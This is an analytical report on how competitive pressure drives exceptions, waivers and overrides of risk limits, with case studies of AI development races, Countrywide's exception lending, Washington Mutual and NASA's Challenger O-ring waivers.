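# How competitive pressure affects exceptions and overrides in risk governance

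## Limits, exceptions and overrides, and how competition bears on them

Risk governance determines how much risk an organisation may accept and who may accept it. A bank decides how much it may lend to one borrower, an aircraft maker decides which faults ground an aeroplane, and a developer of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) decides which safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. Each decision sets a limit, which is a stated maximum of risk or minimum of protection that people need permission to depart from. Organisations do depart from their limits, often because of competition. When a competitor will do what a limit forbids, an organisation that keeps to the limit loses a customer, a contract or a lead, so whoever can approve an exception comes under pressure to do so.

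### How a limit works

Banking has an unusually explicit system of risk limits because regulators wrote it down after the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that works with the G20 governments, issued guidance in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). Under this guidance, a bank's board approves its risk appetite, the total amount of risk the bank is willing to bear. The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer then divide that total into limits for each line of business and each kind of risk. The chief risk officer monitors exposures against the limits, and the heads of the business lines must report breaches promptly and not interfere with the risk staff. The bank's board must ask what happened after each breach.

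Practitioners call this division of labour the three lines. The Journal of Accountancy article *3 lines of defense model for risk management gets major update* describes its original form, in which managers control the risks of their own business in the first line, specialists monitor risk in the second, and internal audit gives independent assurance in the third. The second line is the risk function, whose staff set and monitor limits and do not report to the business that takes the risk. Auditors check, among other things, whether anyone noticed the breaches and reported them upwards, but they do not approve loans. The board sits above all three lines, and the Institute of Internal Auditors holds it "ultimately accountable for governance".

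Permission to exceed a limit usually comes from someone named in the policy, and larger excesses need approval from someone more senior. Every workable rule needs a way to allow exceptions, because whoever writes it cannot foresee every case. Without one, staff facing an absurd result can only accept it or quietly ignore the rule, and many will ignore it. The Financial Stability Board therefore wants limits to be adaptable. A business line may have a higher limit, with senior approval, if the bank as a whole stays within its risk appetite, for instance by cutting risk elsewhere.

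### Six routes round a limit

A hypothetical haulage firm illustrates how the routes differ. The firm bars drivers from working more than nine hours a day, and its safety manager enforces the rule.

| Route | What happens at the haulage firm | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated breach | Drivers log ten hours; the safety manager sees the timesheets and does nothing | The timesheets, but no decision |
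| Exception (or waiver) | The safety manager lets one driver work ten hours today, provided he starts late tomorrow | A signed permission, if somebody files it |
| Override | The safety manager refuses, and the managing director sends the lorry anyway | Only if one of them put it in writing |
| Limit increase | The firm raises the maximum to ten hours | The approval of the new limit |
| Change of measure | Loading time stops counting as work | A technical note that few people read |
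| Rewriting the policy | The firm replaces the nine-hour rule with a duty not to drive when tired | A new text, which a reader can compare with the old one |

The late start in the second row is a compensating control, a substitute protection that the firm requires as a condition of the exception. An override differs from an exception in who decides. Someone with higher authority overrules the person responsible for making the judgement.

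Paperwork matters less than it seems to, because the last three routes remove the breach. An auditor who counts ten-hour days will find them after a tolerated breach, an exception or an override. Once the firm raises the limit, stops counting loading time or rewrites the rule, the auditor will find no breaches, though the drivers are just as tired. The only evidence is then the change to the rule, which the auditor has to know to look for.

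Lenders can also grant exceptions without documenting them. In 2021 the CFPB, the US regulator of consumer lending, reported that mortgage lenders lacked oversight of the price exceptions their loan officers granted, and that they had discriminated against African American and female borrowers in granting them. These exceptions were discounts, so the lenders' exposure to default was not the issue. According to Mondaq's *First CFPB Supervisory Highlights issued under Director Chopra*, the lenders allowed exceptions for applicants who had a competing offer, under an unwritten policy that the customer had to raise the matter. Examiners found exceptions for white and male borrowers with no evidence that the customer had asked. The lenders had not kept the supporting documents, so nobody could check afterwards whether the competing offers had existed.

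### How competition acts on the decision

Suppose a client wants a loan above the limit and mentions that another bank has already agreed to it. If the risk officer refuses, the client leaves that week, the sales team can calculate the lost income, and everyone knows who made the decision. But if the refusal prevented a default, the avoided loss is not recorded anywhere. Pay often adds to the pressure to approve, since sales staff and their managers commonly earn bonuses on volume. The Financial Stability Board tells boards to include incentives for staying within the risk appetite in pay, presumably because ordinary bonuses don't provide them.

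Suppose a hypothetical exception earns $10 million whatever happens and carries a 2% chance of a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $20 million, so granting the exception leaves the firm $10 million worse off on average. Yet the manager who grants it looks right 98 times in 100 and collects the reward. If the firm grants twenty such exceptions a year, each independent of the others, the chance that none goes wrong is 0.98^20, or about 67%. In about two years out of three, the firm earns $200 million from its exceptions and loses nothing, even though the expected result is a net loss of $200 million a year. A manager has about a 30% chance of going three years without a loss.

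By then the firm has sixty clean exceptions. They are thin evidence that the limit was too strict all along, though someone will argue that it was. An exception breaks even at a 1% chance of loss, and at that rate a clean run of sixty has a probability of about 55%, compared with 30% at the true rate. Long clean runs also lead organisations to regard a known fault as ordinary, which the literature on NASA's space shuttle calls normalisation of deviance. The probabilities above also generously assume that losses are independent. Loans that a bank made to match its rivals will tend to go bad together, for example when house prices fall, which makes clean years more common and the bad year worse without changing the average.

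Competitors' decisions also change what counts as reasonable. If three competitors have approved a risk, a manager who refuses it has to argue that all three are wrong, while one who approves it can point to them if it ends badly. The Financial Stability Board allows banks to refer to market benchmarks but says that limits "should not be strictly based on comparison to peers". This caution is justified because three approvals are evidence about the risk only if three lenders examined it, and if each was matching the others, none of them may have done so.

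Bank lending provides a regular measure of competitive pressure, because the US Federal Reserve asks lenders every quarter whether they have changed their standards or terms, and why. In *The July 2026 Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* (2026), 19 banks rated the importance of competition as a reason for easing on business loans. Eleven called it very important, six somewhat important and two unimportant. No other reason was very important to more than two banks. Greater tolerance for risk was unimportant to 13 of the 18 banks that rated it and very important to none, so most of these lenders, by their own account, did not ease because they wanted more risk. Of the ten banks that rated weaker competition as a reason for tightening, only one called it very important. Competition may therefore loosen terms more readily than its absence tightens them, but ten banks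 are too few to establish this.

In the Federal Reserve's January 2026 survey, every bank that had eased business-loan standards or terms cited more aggressive competition as an important reason. It was also a leading reason in the October 2025 and April 2026 surveys.

Most of the July easing, however, concerned price and size, and a cheaper loan does not breach a limit. Fifteen of 56 banks narrowed the interest margin they charged larger firms, while three eased the standards for approving such loans and three tightened them. The survey does cover more than written policy, because the Federal Reserve instructs banks to report a change in enforcement as a change in policy. A lender that had stopped enforcing a standard should therefore appear as having eased it, if it answers candidly.

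Competition does not always outweigh concerns about risk. In the euro area in the last quarter of 2025, competition loosened standards for housing loans while banks' view of the risks tightened them, leaving a very small net easing, according to *The euro area bank lending survey*, carried by EIN Presswire. US banks tightened lending requirements for small businesses in the third quarter of 2026, citing the economy and troubled industries, according to UA.News' *US banks tighten lending requirements for small businesses*.

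### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitive pressure among teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can improve its chances by cutting safety. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), or full safety where that figure exceeds 1. More competitors therefore mean less safety, because a team with many rivals will probably lose, and its cut corners can cause a disaster only if it wins. Information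 also raises the danger. With µ at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas give two teams a disaster risk of zero when they know nothing, 33% when each knows its own capability and 42% when each knows everyone's. For five teams the figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. Extra teams can lower the danger, however, if teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team with no need to cut corners.

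The teams in this model choose once and cannot make agreements. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) changes those assumptions. In its model, firms facing a high risk of disaster relative to their profits prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot monitor one another well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other quits first. This is consistent with the older result on information, which concerns knowing how strong a rival is rather than whether it has stopped.

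Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, agrees that more labs make each one race harder. Gan also finds that when one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all of them jointly, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. In the paper's calibration, three racing labs pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Gan takes the 18 months as an input from a published scenario, so the gap illustrates the mechanism and should not be read as a forecast.

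*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Contrary to the preregistered predictions, neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor a player's measured attitude to risk made a significant difference to players' choices. In unplanned analyses, the most consistent predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent having just made one. Falling behind also predicted Unsafe choices, but less consistently, with a statistically significant effect in only one of the two fullest regressions. These exploratory findings from a stylised game are modest evidence,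 but they fit the idea that people take their standard of acceptable risk from their rivals.

### When the rule is wrong

A limit is an estimate made in advance, and it can be too strict. Risk officers also have an incentive to be strict, because a loss they approved will be held against them, while a good deal they blocked is soon forgotten outside the sales team. *IIA Issues Important Update to Three Lines Model* (Institute of Internal Auditors, 2020) describes risk decisions as being "as much about seizing opportunities as it is about defensive moves". The override at the haulage firm may be the better decision, because the managing director may know that the lorry is carrying medicine to a hospital, which the safety manager's brief doesn't cover.

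Competitors' experience can provide evidence that a limit is too tight. If other hauliers have run ten-hour days for years with no more accidents per mile, the nine-hour rule is probably reducing deliveries without improving safety. This comparison works because road accidents are frequent enough to count. It works badly for rare, very large losses, which are the ones organisations most need limits for, because sixty cases without a loss hardly help distinguish a sound practice from a ruinous one.

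So the case for an override depends heavily on the reason given. "Our rivals' accident figures are no worse than ours" is a claim about the risk, which the safety manager can check. "Our rivals will take the job if we don't" is a claim about what the company would lose by refusing, which has no bearing on how tired the driver is. The second reason has some force where the harm falls on everyone, because a refusal prevents less harm if a rival goes ahead anyway, though even in Gan's model a lab that slows down alone still reduces the shared danger somewhat. It has much less force in lending, where a bank that refuses a bad loan avoids the loss even if another bank makes the loan. If a procedure requires people to record which of the two reasons they are relying on, someone else can at least test that reason later.

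## Countrywide, 2005–2007, where exceptions were granted to match rival lenders

Countrywide Financial was the largest home lender in the United States before the financial crisis, and it treated the fact that a competitor would make a loan as a reason to offer it too. It lent $229 billion in 2005, $243 billion in 2006 and $205 billion in 2007. It sold most of these mortgages to investors, chiefly as mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors from the repayments on a pool of home loans. Bank of America bought the company in 2008, when it was near collapse.

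A mortgage lender's underwriting guidelines typically set a minimum credit score, a maximum loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's price) and a maximum debt-to-income ratio (the share of the borrower's income that goes to debt payments). An underwriting exception approves a loan that falls outside one of these limits. Lenders usually justify an exception with a compensating factor, meaning a strength elsewhere in the application. For example, a borrower whose debt payments take 45% of her income, against a limit of 40%, might have enough savings to cover two years of mortgage payments. A compensating factor is an existing fact about the borrower that the guideline doesn't cover, whereas a compensating control adds new protection.

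The two main accounts of Countrywide's exceptions differ in legal standing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued three former executives in June 2009, and its claims remain allegations because the case settled before trial. Bank of America, which had acquired Countrywide, acknowledged the statement of facts annexed to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2014), although no court tested those facts either.

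### Matching other lenders' products

The SEC (2009) alleged that Countrywide followed a "supermarket" strategy, widening its guidelines to match any product a competitor offered. In its complaint, the SEC said the company matched "even loans offered by primarily subprime originators", lenders specialising in borrowers with poor credit. The SEC also alleged that by the end of 2006 the guidelines were as wide as they had ever been and that Countrywide was making a growing number of loans as exceptions to them.

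Bank of America gave a milder but similar account, acknowledging to the Department of Justice that Countrywide wanted 30% of the market and tried to offer every kind of mortgage available from "legitimate competing lenders". Staff studied competitors' products and expanded Countrywide's range to match or exceed them.

A lender that matches its loosest rival on each product ends up with the loosest terms in the market across its whole range, even though each rival may be loose in only one product. Widening the guidelines also raises the limits, so a count of exceptions understates how much Countrywide loosened its lending.

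In October 2004, Countrywide's chief credit officer described the prevailing standard as "If we can price it, then we will offer it". In May 2007, the same executive wrote that a core principle behind the guidelines was "salability", except for loans meant for the portfolio of Countrywide's own bank.

### The route of an exception loan

Countrywide had a formal procedure for exceptions, which Bank of America described in the statement of facts:

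1. A branch underwriter could approve any application that met the ordinary guidelines, called the Loan Program Guides. If an application did not meet them, the underwriter could refer it to more experienced colleagues at a Structured Loan Desk.
2. That desk applied the "Shadow Guidelines", which generally allowed lower credit scores and higher loan-to-value ratios. It could approve an exception if the loan met these and had compensating factors. It could also refuse, or propose different terms, such as a larger down payment.
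3. If the loan failed the Shadow Guidelines too, the desk could send it to a further desk in secondary marketing. Staff there decided whether Countrywide could price the loan and sell it to investors and, if so, supplied a price.
4. The application then went back to the branch underwriter, who under company policy made the final decision.

Much of this resembles good practice. Harder cases went to more experienced staff, a second set of written limits applied, and the approver needed a reason. The problem was the third step, where the test changed from whether the borrower was likely to repay to whether an investor would buy the loan. An investor's price can be a useful check on risk only if the investor knows what is in the pool. But Countrywide's offering documents did not disclose what percentage of the loans were exceptions.

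In July 2005 a Countrywide executive told the Structured Loan Desk to allow exceptions on every program for loans under $3 million. Until then the desk could grant them only on two products, a 30-year fixed-rate loan and a loan whose rate was fixed for five years. The desk would price the new exceptions much as it priced the existing ones, and would assume that Countrywide would securitise every loan. The exception price therefore started from what the company expected to get for the loan, with no separate charge for departing from the guideline that Bank of America described.

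Outside firms checked samples of loans before many of these sales. Countrywide sometimes gave them a third set of standards, the "Seller Loan Program Guides", which it had derived from loans it had previously made and sold, so past exceptions became part of the standards for checking new loans. These guides were often looser than both the ordinary and the Shadow Guidelines. Some allowed debts of up to 55% of income, while some documents for investors described general ceilings of 38% and 40%.

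Late in 2006, after analysing some competitors' products, Countrywide introduced a further expansion called "Extreme Alt-A" (Alt-A loans rank between prime and subprime). The Structured Loan Desk still handled these loans, but its underwriters no longer had to identify compensating factors. Countrywide's own modelling had projected default rates under stressed conditions in the high 30s or low 40s per cent for a number of categories, and in the 50s for a few. The presentation to the committee reviewing the program included the words "poor performance should be expected". One executive called Extreme Alt-A a "hazardous product" and wanted a plan to sell the loans so that Countrywide kept none of the credit risk.

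### How common exceptions were, and how they performed

Exceptions accounted for about 15% of the nonconforming loans made through Countrywide's retail branches, according to a June 2005 presentation to its credit risk committee. Nonconforming loans did not qualify for sale to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage buyers. In May 2006 exceptions accounted for, by value, about 30% of certain prime fixed-rate loans, 40% of Pay-Option loans and 50% of one group of loans with expanded criteria. A Pay-Option loan lets the borrower pay less than the interest due and adds the shortfall to the debt. The 2005 and 2006 figures cover different products, so they cannot be used to calculate a growth rate, but Bank of America acknowledged that the number of exceptions was rising.

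A report to the same committee, also dated 28 June 2005, found that certain exception loans above $650,000 were "performing 2.8x worse overall" than loans made without exceptions. One month later the company opened exceptions to all its programs.

The 2.8 figure covers large nonconforming loans made since 2004, so the oldest were only about eighteen months old, and the statement of facts does not define "worse". A higher default rate also does not by itself make loans unprofitable. Suppose that 2% of compliant loans default and the lender loses 40% of the balance each time. The expected loss is 0.8% of the amount lent. At 2.8 times the default rate, it is 2.24%, and the lender could offset the difference by collecting an extra 1.44% of the amount lent over the life of the loan.

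The share of exceptions in a loan pool also matters. If exceptions go bad at 2.8 times the rate of other loans, they account for about a third of the bad loans when they make up 15% of the pool, and about two-thirds when they make up 40%. The larger share also raises the pool's overall rate of bad loans by about 35%. These figures are illustrative, because nobody showed that the ratio held for all of Countrywide's exceptions. But they indicate why the percentage would have mattered to an investor who knew only that the company sometimes made exceptions.

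Countrywide was more cautious with loans it meant to keep. In August 2005 its chairman and chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, told colleagues that the company's bank should hold Pay-Option loans only if they were to owner-occupiers with good credit scores, because a jump in payments could end in "a financial and reputational catastrophe". The president of the home-loan business objected that the pool left for investors would be "overly concentrated with higher risk loans". Mozilo replied that there was a price either way, and that the company would know the price if it sold the weaker loans. The bank later tightened its standards for the loans it kept, while Countrywide went on making and selling Pay-Option loans, including some as exceptions.

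Countrywide could enforce a limit when it expected to bear the loss itself. In June 2007 its chief investment officer wrote that, while investors were buying easily, the Structured Loan Desk had been a way to lend outside guidelines and "not let our views of risk get in the way". Countrywide made these loans to compete for borrowers, but it could make them so freely because somebody else would own them.

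### The chief risk officer's objections

John McMurray, Countrywide's former chief risk officer, described a different set of exceptions in a deposition for the SEC's case, for borrowers known inside the company as "Friends of Angelo" (Los Angeles Times, *Countrywide's Angelo Mozilo made exceptions for VIP mortgages, exec testifies*, 2010). McMurray did not normally deal with individual loans, but an executive who supervised underwriting brought him some that Mozilo had authorised. These included mortgages totalling $4.8 million for the television announcer Ed McMahon, one of which ended in default.

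McMurray was concerned that borrowers were getting large loans with smaller down payments, or less home equity, than the guidelines allowed. For loans of that size, the rule was supposed to be a "hard stop" with no exceptions. Mozilo answered in one email: "What is McMurray doing looking at this loan? I've already approved it." In another, he complained that a company with such a large balance sheet could surely find room for one loan. McMurray testified that he had more than once asked his immediate boss to suggest to his own superiors that the program have more structure, instead of Mozilo running it "off the side of his desk".

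These were favours made with no competing lender to match, so they provide little direct evidence about competition. The SEC used them to argue that the chief executive had set an example for everyone else. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC* (2010), the agency's filing claimed that "the 'exceptions' culture at Countrywide started at the top". That is plausible, but a few dozen or even a few hundred loans to well-connected people cannot account for 40% of a product line. The supermarket strategy and the ease of selling loans explain more.

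The chief risk officer had qualified concerns about ordinary lending. In May 2006 a study compared the incomes some borrowers had stated on their applications with their tax returns. It suggested that about 40% of the bank's loans with reduced documentation might have income overstated by more than 10%. The chief risk officer replied in June that he had seen basically identical results elsewhere and was "no fan" of such loans. But he also warned colleagues against treating every discrepancy as a misrepresentation, since borrowers may count support from relatives, and many try to report as little income as possible to the tax authorities. He added that on most Pay-Option loans Countrywide did not charge more for reduced documentation, so it collected nothing extra for the missing evidence. He offered this as some reassurance, because it meant honest borrowers had no reason to avoid the product.

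### The defence and the settlement

Mozilo and his co-defendants, David Sambol and Eric Sieracki, denied wrongdoing. Their lawyers argued that exception loans were common in the industry and that Countrywide had told investors it made them, the Los Angeles Times reported. Their lawyers also said in a filing that stockholders understood the guidelines had expanded over time and that the company had described the riskier loans in documents for buyers of its securities, according to HousingWire's *Countrywide CEO says SEC admits investors knew about risky lending*.

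Other evidence in the 2014 settlement supports the claim about the industry. Merrill Lynch, an investment bank that Bank of America also later acquired, bought mortgages from other lenders and hired outside firms to check samples. One of these firms reviewed 55,529 loans between early 2006 and mid-2007 and gave 12,888 of them, or 23%, its lowest grade, for reasons such as a missing document or a breach of guidelines without enough compensating factors. Merrill Lynch granted waivers for 4,099 of those, nearly a third, and bought them anyway. A consultant in its due diligence department asked in an email how long to spend on loans that a senior manager was going to keep "regardless of issues".

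Countrywide's policy was to copy other lenders, so the prevalence of exceptions is weak evidence that they were safe. Many of its documents did mention exceptions, as the defence said, and typically described them as loans with compensating factors. Bank of America acknowledged that the documents generally did not disclose the scale of the practice or the 2.8 figure.

Judge John Walter refused to dismiss the SEC's suit against Mozilo, remarking that poor underwriting would matter to investors in a company whose business was selling mortgages, according to American Banker's *SEC Suit Against Mozilo Is Upheld*. When he later refused to decide the case without a trial, he said it "remains to be seen" whether the SEC could convince a jury, according to American Banker's *Mozilo's SEC Trial Set for October*.

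The case settled before trial. In October 2010 the SEC (2010) announced that Mozilo would pay a $22.5 million penalty, then its largest against a senior executive of a public company, and give up $45 million in gains. He also accepted a permanent bar from serving as an officer or director of a public company. Sambol agreed to a $520,000 penalty, liability for $5 million in gains and a three-year bar. Sieracki agreed to pay $130,000 and not to practise before the SEC for a year. None of them admitted or denied the allegations. The case concerned what the executives told investors and, for Mozilo, his share sales, so even a verdict for the SEC would not have settled whether lending by exception was imprudent in itself.

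### Washington Mutual

Risk officers and management clashed more openly at Washington Mutual, a Seattle savings bank that regulators closed in September 2008. Two of its former chief risk officers testified to the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in April 2010. James Vanasek, chief risk officer until the end of 2005, said that mortgage managers had encouraged policy exceptions as well as authorising them, and that he had tried to restrain the riskiest lending without steady support from his superiors. His successor, Ronald Cathcart, said that senior managers had shut him out of important decisions. He told a director in early 2008 that he could no longer do his job, and by his account the chairman dismissed him within weeks. McMurray left Countrywide to become chief risk officer at Washington Mutual, according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Names Chief Risk Officer*.

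Kerry Killinger, the bank's former chief executive, disputed that it had lent recklessly. He told the subcommittee that he had warned publicly about the housing market from 2005 and that the bank had cut back as conditions worsened. David Schneider, who had run its home-loan business, described efforts to tighten standards and reduce riskier products. These accounts are partly compatible with Vanasek's, since a bank can shrink its lending and still make too many exceptions. Each witness also had a reputation to protect, which gave Vanasek, as a risk officer, reason to emphasise his objections and the executives reason to emphasise their caution.

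### Whether exceptions perform worse in general

Exceptions will usually default more often than compliant loans because the borrower is weaker on at least one measure that predicts default. A higher default rate therefore doesn't show that the person who approved them judged badly. A better test of that person's judgement is whether it improves on the predictions of a credit score or formula.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied a car lender that randomly assigned 140,000 loan applications to human underwriters or to an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often. The gap was wider for complex loans and where the underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. Random assignment makes this strong evidence about that lender, but the study compares two whole methods of underwriting and does not isolate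 the effect of exceptions to a score.

Iyer, Khwaja, Luttmer and colleagues (2016) found the opposite in *Screening Peers Softly*, a study of an online market where ordinary people lent to one another. Lenders saw a borrower's broad credit category and whatever else the borrower had posted, but not the exact credit score. The interest rates they settled on predicted default 45% more accurately than that score did. People can therefore find useful information that a score omits. However, these lenders were risking their own money, whereas a Countrywide underwriter was approving a loan that the company planned to sell.

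Removing discretion also causes problems. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied a bank that decided loans on recorded figures alone and paid its loan officers by volume. When an application fell short of the cut-off, officers tended to re-enter it with altered figures until it passed. Loans that took more attempts defaulted more often, which suggests that officers were changing the figures to make a sale rather than to correct honest mistakes. A bank that bans exceptions without changing the reasons people want them may make many of the same loans, with no record that anyone departed from the rule.

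## NASA's space shuttle, 1985–2003, where known faults were waived

Unlike Countrywide, which sold the risk on its loans, NASA could not sell the risk of losing a space shuttle. Its rules also required senior officials to sign for exceptions. Yet it kept flying with a booster seal whose design one of its engineers had called "unacceptable" in 1977. On 28 January 1986 that seal failed, destroying the shuttle Challenger and killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, questioned the people who had decided to launch. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published in June 1986, is the main record of what they did.

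### Waivers and launch constraints

NASA required most shuttle systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the crew could still end the mission safely if a part failed. Engineers rated each part by the worst result of its failure. Criticality 1 meant loss of life or of the vehicle, Criticality 2 meant loss of the mission, and Criticality 3 covered everything else. An added R, as in 1R, meant that a backup would also have to fail to cause that result. A Criticality 1 part did not meet the fail-safe requirement, so NASA could fly it only under a waiver, supported by written reasons for keeping the design.

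Decisions passed through four levels. Contractors were at Level IV. Each project manager at Level III was responsible for one element of the shuttle, such as the boosters, which the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed. Level II was the shuttle program office in Houston, and Level I was NASA headquarters in Washington.

A launch constraint dealt with faults that appeared in service. Under Marshall's procedure, an open problem with a critical part barred launch until staff had prevented it from recurring or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. A waiver of the fail-safe rule carried over from flight to flight, but a constraint required a new decision before each launch. The project office also had to tell Level II about any constraint.

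### A seal with a doubtful backup

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each "field joint" between segments, and putty shielded the rings from hot gas. The joint that attached the nozzle also had two rings.

In a 1977 test, pressure bent the field joint open, although its designers had expected it to close, and the gap could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, recommended a redesign. Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, did not think the test showed a serious problem. NASA rated the joint 1R in 1980, but acknowledged in the entry that nobody could verify that the backup would work once pressure passed about 40% of its maximum. Marshall removed the R in December 1982, after more tests.

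The joint now needed a waiver. The Rogers Commission found that Glynn Lunney, who ran the program office, approved the new rating after a telephone conversation with Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, without convening the board that normally reviewed such changes. L. Michael Weeks signed the waiver at headquarters on 28 March 1983, a week before the next flight. Two officials told investigators that NASA had approved it so that the flight could go ahead. Weeks denied any connection and recalled that people thought the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had". Lunney testified that he had expected the second ring to work except when the parts' dimensions combined unusually badly. Many problem reports still listed the joint as 1R, one of them five weeks after the accident. NASA had therefore waived the requirement for a backup while many of its managers still believed the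 joint had one.

### Rising damage and the 1985 constraint

Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings in the booster joints, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one. By 1984 engineers had calculated that the gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA accepted the damage on the basis of that difference, a margin of about 5%. Later tests showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal.

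Damage on the April 1985 flight exceeded all these figures. Inspectors found that one primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches, against a recent prediction of 0.070, and had apparently never sealed. The second ring was also damaged but had held. In July, Mulloy and a Marshall committee imposed a launch constraint, which Mulloy then waived for each of the next six flights.

Mulloy did have a technical reason. Before each launch, technicians tested the sealing rings with compressed air, and Marshall concluded that at 100 pounds per square inch the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing. Marshall raised the pressure to 200 so that the air would blow through the putty and expose a bad ring. In this report's terms, the stronger test was a compensating control. But it also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. Nozzle joints showed damage on 12%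 of flights when they were tested at 50 pounds, 56% at 100 and 88% at 200. Mulloy testified that he knew the test could cause such holes.

Mulloy also applied the constraint only to the less dangerous joint. NASA rated the nozzle joint 1R, with a working backup, and the field joint, the type that failed on Challenger, 1, without one. When Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked him why he had put no constraint on the field joint, he said that until then primary rings had sealed even when damaged. She suggested that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joint too. He answered that the 100-pound test had probably hidden a nozzle ring that could never have sealed, and that technicians were already testing the field joints at 200 pounds.

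Managers at Levels I and II did not know about the constraint or its waivers. Marshall and Thiokol did brief headquarters on the erosion in August 1985, and the Rogers Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight. But Marshall and Thiokol advised that flying was safe while work on a fix continued, and headquarters let the flights go on.

In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote the request to close the O-ring problem, though his team had not yet solved it. When Rogers asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the request, but staff recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. The records therefore showed neither a launch constraint nor a seventh waiver when Challenger flew.

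### The eve of the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier launch, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had passed the primary rings. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's booster director at the launch site, arranged a conference call and asked that engineers, rather than program managers, make the decision.

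The main call between Utah, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, explained that cold rubber hardens and moves more slowly into the gap, comparing it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. If the primary ring sealed too late, the joint might already have opened too far for the second ring to work. In a bench test, rubber at 100°F had kept contact as the metal moved away. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

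Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he could not. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, at first stood by his engineers and then asked for five minutes to talk privately.

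During the half-hour break, Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they concluded that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers made the decision among themselves. Kilminster then told NASA that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launch. The managers reasoned that the primary ring could tolerate losing three times as much material as in the worst earlier case, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. NASA had accepted in its own documents that the second ring worked at the first moment of ignition, but the engineers feared that cold would delay sealing until after that moment.

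A manager at Kennedy asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Formally, there had been no override, because Lund, the head of engineering, had changed his own recommendation. He later told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove it was ready to fly, but that night it had tried to prove the motor would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

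Better analysis might have made the engineers' case. The managers compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, which showed no pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found field-joint damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. The stronger leak test complicates this comparison, because all four cold flights came after NASA introduced it for the field joints. Six of the 15 flights after that change had damage, which makes the chance about 1 in 90. These odds somewhat overstate the evidence for cold, because the Commission chose its dividing line after the accident, but the bench test also supported that explanation.

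Late that night, Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager. They told him that NASA might lose some booster parachutes in rough seas, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained that the sea conditions fell outside a written launch criterion but that none existed for joint temperature, so he believed he needed no waiver and Level III could settle the matter. Aldrich, the launch director and the headquarters official responsible for the launch all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Rogers Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite safety staff to the call.

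### Schedule, customer and competitors

There is strong evidence that the shuttle program as a whole was under schedule pressure. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, had scheduled 15 for 1986 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. Some contract workers at Kennedy worked 72 hours a week or more, and fatigue contributed to a serious fuelling incident three weeks before the Challenger accident. The Rogers Commission wrote, cautiously, that the need to meet customers' launch dates "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns".

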